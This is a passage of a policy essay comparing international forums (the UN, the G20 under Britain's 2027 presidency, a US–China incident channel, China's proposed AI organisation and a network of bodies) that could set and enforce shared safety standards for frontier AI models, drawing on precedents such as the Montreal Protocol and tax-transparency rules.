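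The clause can therefore give a veto back to the countries that a club was meant to bypass. In the five-country example, suppose that an agreement takes effect only when its members supply half of all models. C, D and E supply only 30 per cent, so if A stays out they need B, which accepts nothing stricter than 3. Counting customers instead of suppliers would be better, because the club's power comes from what its members buy. A clause requiring members to account for, say, 40 per cent of world spending on AI services would reassure the founders without making any developer's home country indispensable, unless that country was also a very large customer.

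### Lighter duties and silent consent

A forum can also keep everyone in by asking less of some members. It might require countries with frontier developers to inspect laboratories and protect model weights, and require other countries only to keep a contact point for incidents. Kenya could then join with few duties. But countries like Kenya are easier to persuade, because they have no frontier laboratories to inspect anyway. It is harder to persuade the countries with the largest developers to accept the heaviest duties, and A and B would want the lightest.

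A forum can update its rules more easily if it treats members' silence as consent. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had formally accepted it, and none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from either more than a third of the members or members that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Similarly, ICAO's council can adopt an aviation standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect, usually within months, unless a majority of member countries register their disapproval.

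This works well against delay, because ministries that don't reply no longer hold up everyone else, but it does little against determined opposition. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects in time is not bound by the change. Norway objected to the commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. An American government that opposed a new AI test would surely object too, although it would have to do so openly and explain why to allies and customers. The method may also be too slow for AI, since governments normally have at least a year to object to an amendment to the treaty on ships.

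### How the Montreal Protocol grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, combined several of these methods. Its signatories agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. Every UN member state has since joined.

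To control a new chemical, members of the Montreal Protocol must amend it, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list, they can make an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months after formal notice. Members must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Members have in practice agreed on adjustments without voting, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

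The protocol also made staying out expensive. It took effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined. Members then stopped buying CFCs from outsiders, and later stopped selling to them and importing their products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members also considered banning outsiders' goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI forum would have the same trouble banning a brake that an uncertified model had helped to design. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment.

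Downs and colleagues cite the early protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They rely on studies which found that the first cuts mostly matched what polluters were already willing to do, and note that much of the reduction came before countries had ratified. This seems a fair judgement of the 1987 text but a poor guide to what followed, because members tightened the rules as scientists confirmed the damage and companies developed substitutes. A shallow treaty can therefore become stricter if it includes a way to tighten its rules.

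An AI forum could copy the two procedures. A majority could change the number of hours that testers spend attacking a safeguard, or lower a capability threshold, while a new kind of duty would need ratification. The double majority would be harder to copy. If one group consisted of countries with frontier developers, and only the United States and China qualified, a majority of that group would require both, so each would again have a veto.

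The politics were also easier in 1987. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to follow, and its largest producer, DuPont, supported international limits before the treaty was signed. In the example's terms, A was one of the keenest members. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air, but nobody can detect an untested language model that way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

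### A different group for each kind of standard

A forum can use different memberships for different tasks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that three groups of countries each write the standards that suit them, with the national AI safety institutes linking their work. It rates each group on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its decisions, and how much technical expertise it would have.

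| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | What it should write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries, and the EU, that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
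| All countries, through ISO and its sister body for electrical standards | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary and technical interfaces |

The ratings seem reasonable, though they are judgements rather than measurements. In August 2024 the global committee had 39 participating countries and had published 31 AI standards. Members typically review a standard every five years, which is tolerable for a definition of "training data" but too slow for a hacking test.

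The paper suggested that Washington and Beijing might agree on incident response, and their narrow deal of 2026 did later cover AI incidents. But the first group looks weaker than it did, because it included the United States, whose government now opposes new international bodies for AI. Without the United States, the remaining signatories would resemble C, D and E, able to agree on strict thresholds but supplying few of the models. They would have to apply those thresholds to American and Chinese models sold in their markets.

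The paper also suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to ISO for adoption worldwide. This would reverse the order of the Montreal Protocol by starting with a few strict members and adding others later. The European Union grew this way after six countries wrote its first rules in the 1950s. Later applicants had to accept most of the existing law before they could join, and they did so to gain access to the members' market. Countries would get no comparable reward for adopting the Seoul standards through ISO, and those that had stayed out of the group could vote to weaken the standards. The founders would therefore need to keep their own version in force while ISO considered the proposal.

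## Which forum could do it

Governments that want a shared standard can use an existing body, create a new one, or divide the work among several. They can compare candidate forums by asking who belongs to each, how members decide, what expertise they can draw on, what the forum can withhold, and how soon it could act.

| Forum | Members | Decisions | Expertise | What it can withhold | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
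| UN General Assembly, with its AI panel and dialogue | 193 states | Votes that do not bind | 40 independent experts | Nothing | Yearly reports now, a new institution in several years |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, deciding for all 193 | Nine votes and no veto | Little of its own | Trade, money and travel, through sanctions | Weeks, if no permanent member objects |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Borrowed, chiefly from Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing itself, though its members are the largest markets | November 2027 |
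| US–China channel | Two states | Both must agree | Both governments and the leading developers | Nothing under the agreement, though each country controls vital supplies | Hours for a warning |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state that joins China's project | Not fixed in the proposal | Chinese developers and universities | Perhaps computing power and training | Depends on its charter |
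| A network of bodies | Different for each task | Different for each body | The broadest | Whatever individual members control | Some parts at once |

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on AI's benefits and risks but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or writes standards.

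The United States objected even to this panel, calling it an overreach and voting against its list of members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The panel could help settle how much harm careless developers do to other countries, the quantity *h* on which much of the case for a forum depends. The UN's climate panel did something similar with its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments signed the climate convention. But AI developers don't have to show the UN's experts their unreleased models, and a yearly report will be several models behind a company that releases one every two months.

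The Security Council, which heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on 23 September 2026, has far more power. Its decisions can bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions. It can also move fast. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 9/11 attacks, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could likewise order every state to make developers report break-ins by their AI agents, without waiting for a treaty.

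However, the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto the Council's resolutions. The Council could punish a small state that sheltered a reckless developer, but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers are. Governments can also abuse its orders. The 2001 resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used the laws that followed against peaceful critics. A resolution on "dangerous AI" would need to define that term precisely.

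The signatories of the Call for Control want UN members to explore a new institution. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 and whose statute took effect in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long from the date of the Call, it would open in spring 2030. The UN General Assembly can create a simpler body faster by resolution. Governments agreed in September 2024 that they wanted a scientific panel, and its members were in place 17 months later. But the Assembly can't give such a body the right to enter a laboratory unless the state concerned agrees.

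China would probably support a UN institution, since its foreign ministry repeated on 28 September that the UN should play the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. American opposition is therefore the main political obstacle. It is serious because an agency that the United States had not joined could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google there.

### Britain's plan for the G20

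Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
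4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The duties to report incidents and admit outside experts would be the easiest to turn into a standard, because an inspector can check whether a developer has fulfilled them. The demand that AI does what people want is much harder. If regulators made it a condition of release, no frontier model would pass, because nobody knows how to ensure it, as the directors of Burnham's own institute wrote to him. Regulators could instead ask a developer to show that it can detect a misbehaving agent and stop it within, say, ten minutes. The last guardrail is a goal rather than a requirement, and governments disagree about who counts as a bad actor. Much will depend on the standards the institute has promised before the Miami summit.

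The G20 decides by consensus, so Burnham needs both Washington and Beijing. Stanciuc reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs both powers (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, described the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

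G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timelines often shift, and the G20 has no permanent staff to continue the work afterwards. South Korea is due to take over the presidency in 2028 and would probably be sympathetic, since it hosted the 2024 AI summit and has its own AI law.

The G20 has moved faster when its largest member wanted it to. Its leaders held their first summit in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and less than five months later they created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate rules for banks. The board has no legal powers, so members put the agreed rules into their own laws. Burnham could copy this design without a treaty, but he lacks an American president who wants the result. A serious AI accident could change that, as the collapse of Lehman Brothers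 did for banking.

Britain has also decided to seek an international agreement before it passes an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By waiting, Britain avoids passing a law that the compact would soon make obsolete. But waiting weakens Burnham's position, because he will be asking other governments to accept outside checks that British law does not yet require. If the compact fails, Britain will also have lost a year. A short law on testers' access to models would be useful with or without a compact.

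For now, Britain's strongest asset is expertise. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, which could give governments without testers a reason to support the compact. Britain could withdraw that help from a country that broke the rules, but this would have little effect on the United States or China, which have their own testers.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

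American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue with another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the visit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered such working groups important for keeping problems from escalating.

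Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American power grid, the American government would have to decide within hours whether China had attacked it. A quick message from Beijing, with enough technical detail for Americans to confirm that the break-in was an accident, could prevent retaliation.

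Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline without such rules can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Their officials sent the notices routinely, so neither side had to decide during a crisis whether to talk.

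Some people in China want rules of this kind for AI. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed three subjects for the China-US dialogue on AI in November. The two countries would define a serious risk; agree on which incidents to report, how soon, and what happens if a government fails to report; and bring more countries into the discussion.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as set for November. The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was that the two presidents agreed humans should always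 be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise goes further than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not affect how companies test or release language models.

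Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that an incident channel helps only once something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before release. An agreement on this would be the most valuable any two countries could make, because it would cover most frontier developers, but it would be very hard to reach. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained open after the meeting. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that Washington would rather stay ahead of Chinese developers than agree on rules with them.

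Neither China nor the United States has used its control over rare earths or chips to bargain for AI safety, and American leverage may be weakening. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can still buy under licence. If so, a threat to withhold those chips would be less effective.

An agreement between two rivals can grow into a wider one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to other governments. Those governments then won promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year after the drafts were presented. Countries outside an American–Chinese AI agreement could bargain in the same way. But a treaty written by the strongest states tends to favour them, as India has long complained about the Non-Proliferation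 Treaty.

### China's proposed organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it at a summit in South Korea that autumn. China wanted the organisation to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries, and to help governments coordinate their rules and technical standards, and it suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. China announced the proposal without a charter, a list of members or a voting rule, so most of the five questions had no answer at that point.

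Many countries might join. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. China has also created a large institution before, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi proposed in October 2013. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, France and Germany joined anyway, and the bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China holds more than a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block the most important decisions.

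The bank attracted members because it had money to lend. An AI organisation would need to offer something comparable. Chinese developers make some of the best open-weight models, but anyone can already download them, so the organisation could not reserve them for members or take them away. It could offer computing power, technical training and help in adapting models to local languages. But China is short of advanced chips and may not have much computing power to spare.

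The organisation's purpose may also conflict with strict safety rules, because a body that exists to spread AI will find it awkward to tell a member to delay a release. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and inspects its use, but its inspectors have a legal right of access under agreements with each country. A Chinese-led body would be more useful for safety if its charter gave members' experts a similar right to test Chinese models before release. Moonshot and Z.ai have both taken some precautions voluntarily, so this is not an unreasonable request.

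### A network instead of a headquarters

In a 2025 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff opposed a single global institution. They argued that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for one body, so governments should rely on a network of overlapping bodies that can adjust as they learn. Many of these bodies already exist, including the national AI safety institutes, ISO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), the G7 and the UN.

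A network can begin work immediately, and no single government can stop all of it. When the United States opposed the UN panel, the safety institutes could keep running joint tests. If one body adopts a poor test, others can show that a better one works.

The internet is the usual example of success. Volunteer engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write its technical rules, and ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates its names and addresses. No treaty obliges companies to follow these rules, but a company that ignores them cannot connect its customers to the rest of the internet, so the rules need little outside enforcement. An AI developer that skips a safety test does not lose access in this way, and its model may even reach customers sooner. An AI network therefore needs some members who will penalize such developers.

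### Do the widest forums have the least to withhold?

Among the candidate forums for AI, those with more members tend to have less leverage, because states that own something valuable seldom let a large group decide who gets it. The UN General Assembly includes every member state but has no power to withhold anything. The United States and China together control most of the leading models and many of the materials and chips needed to build more.

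Some bodies with broad membership do have leverage, though. The World Trade Organization has 166 members, and its judges can authorise a country that wins a dispute to retaliate. In 2019 they let the United States impose extra tariffs on $7.5 billion a year of European goods because of subsidies to Airbus. The International Monetary Fund has 191 members and can refuse a loan to a government that will not change its policies. The Montreal Protocol combined universal membership with trade restrictions. Among the candidates for AI, the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the whole UN.

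Small groups can also be weak. The US–China agreement has only two members, yet it contains no penalty. A forum's leverage depends on whether those who control a benefit have agreed to make it conditional on following the rules.

Broad institutions that have leverage usually gave strong countries something in return. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, and the United States has enough votes to block major decisions. Security Council vetoes protect the five permanent members. WTO members gave one another market access, which nearly all of them wanted. For AI, a broad forum is unlikely to gain control over chips, because the few chip producers have little reason to share that control. It has a better chance with market access, which many governments control. Those governments' combined purchases matter only if the governments act together,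 so a forum with a hundred members could still be weaker than the EU alone.

### One body writes, another checks, a third punishes

No candidate combines wide membership, deep expertise and leverage, but governments can divide the work among bodies that each have one, as they did to fight tax evasion. In 2014 the OECD published a standard under which banks identify foreign customers and tax authorities automatically send each other the account details every year. The G20 endorsed it. A separate body, the Global Forum on tax transparency, with more than 170 members, checks whether countries follow it. National governments and the EU decide on penalties, such as extra taxes on payments to blacklisted countries.

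The standard partly worked. The economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated that it reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by about 11.5 per cent. They also found signs that some of the money moved to the United States, which had not adopted the standard.

Britain's AI institute and its counterparts in the international network could write the tests, since they have the expertise and can revise a test within months. The G20 or the UN could endorse the tests to give them wider legitimacy. The proposed industry authority could give technical advice but would have no vote. An institute in the developer's home country would examine the model, and a second institute would repeat some of the work. The European Commission and national regulators would then decide whether to impose fines or refuse access, under laws their own courts can review. The UN's scientific panel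 could report each year on whether the tests still measured anything useful.

Separating enforcement from writing the tests makes the body that writes them less tempting to capture, because it cannot ban a model itself. A regulator that relies on another body's findings also has to explain its decision if it punishes a developer that passed.

Sharing evidence also makes small markets count. In the earlier example, a developer gained $0.4 billion by skipping a month of testing and faced an expected fine of only $0.3 billion. Suppose that two smaller countries can each fine the developer $0.4 billion and that each, like the large market, has an even chance of acting on a proven breach.

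| Who uses the evidence | Expected cost to the developer ($ billion) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The large market alone | 0.30 | Skip the test |
| All three, each with its own investigators | 0.32 | Skip the test |
| All three, sharing one set of findings | 0.46 | Comply |

In the middle row, the small countries have only a 0.1 chance of proving a breach by themselves, so their fines add very little. With shared findings, they can rely on the large market's 0.8 chance, and their fines change the outcome.

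Regulators would need permission to share this evidence, because many laws forbid them from sending a company's confidential files abroad. Competition authorities reviewing the same merger usually ask the companies for a waiver, which the companies tend to grant because they want a quick decision. A developer under investigation would have no such reason to help, so governments would have to make evidence sharing a condition of market access.

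### Gaps and rival standards

If several bodies divide the work, each may assume another is dealing with a problem. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International was registered in Luxembourg, ran its business largely from London and operated in about 70 countries, and no supervisor was responsible for all of it. The bank hid enormous losses and fraud for years before regulators closed it in July 1991. An AI developer could likewise train a model in one country, test it in a second and run its agents in a third.

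Rival standards are a further risk. Washington might recognise an industry standard, Beijing might promote its own through the new organisation, and Brussels might keep the AI Act. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the United States and China are moving further apart. With several standards to choose from, developers would look for the easiest certificate. Bank customers behaved this way when the G20 first put pressure on tax havens in 2009. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that the agreements havens signed mainly led depositors to move money to havens that had signed fewer, and hardly changed the total hidden offshore.

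A supporter of the network can answer that a single forum would also have gaps, because the United States would not join it, so the realistic choice is between one incomplete body and several. Some of the network's gaps are fairly easy to close. In 1992, after the bank's collapse, an international committee of bank supervisors agreed that one home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole, and that other countries could restrict a bank if its home authority was inadequate. An AI network could similarly assign every frontier developer a lead regulator and let other members step in if that regulator did nothing.

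Different standards can be workable if countries accept one another's evidence. American companies follow American accounting rules, while most other countries require or allow international ones. Since 2007 the United States has let foreign companies that use the full international rules sell shares there without converting their accounts. The change followed years of work to bring the two sets of rules closer. AI regulators could similarly accept a foreign test if it covered the same dangers, gave testers enough time and access, and produced results that another institute could repeat.

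The reply is convincing for countries that want much the same thing, such as Britain, Canada and the EU members, but less so for the United States and China. Each suspects that the other's companies serve their own country's security services. Accountants can also check a balance sheet without handling anything as sensitive as the weights of an unreleased model. The two governments could start with open-weight models, which both can test without asking for access, and compare results before deciding whether to trust each other's tests of anything secret.
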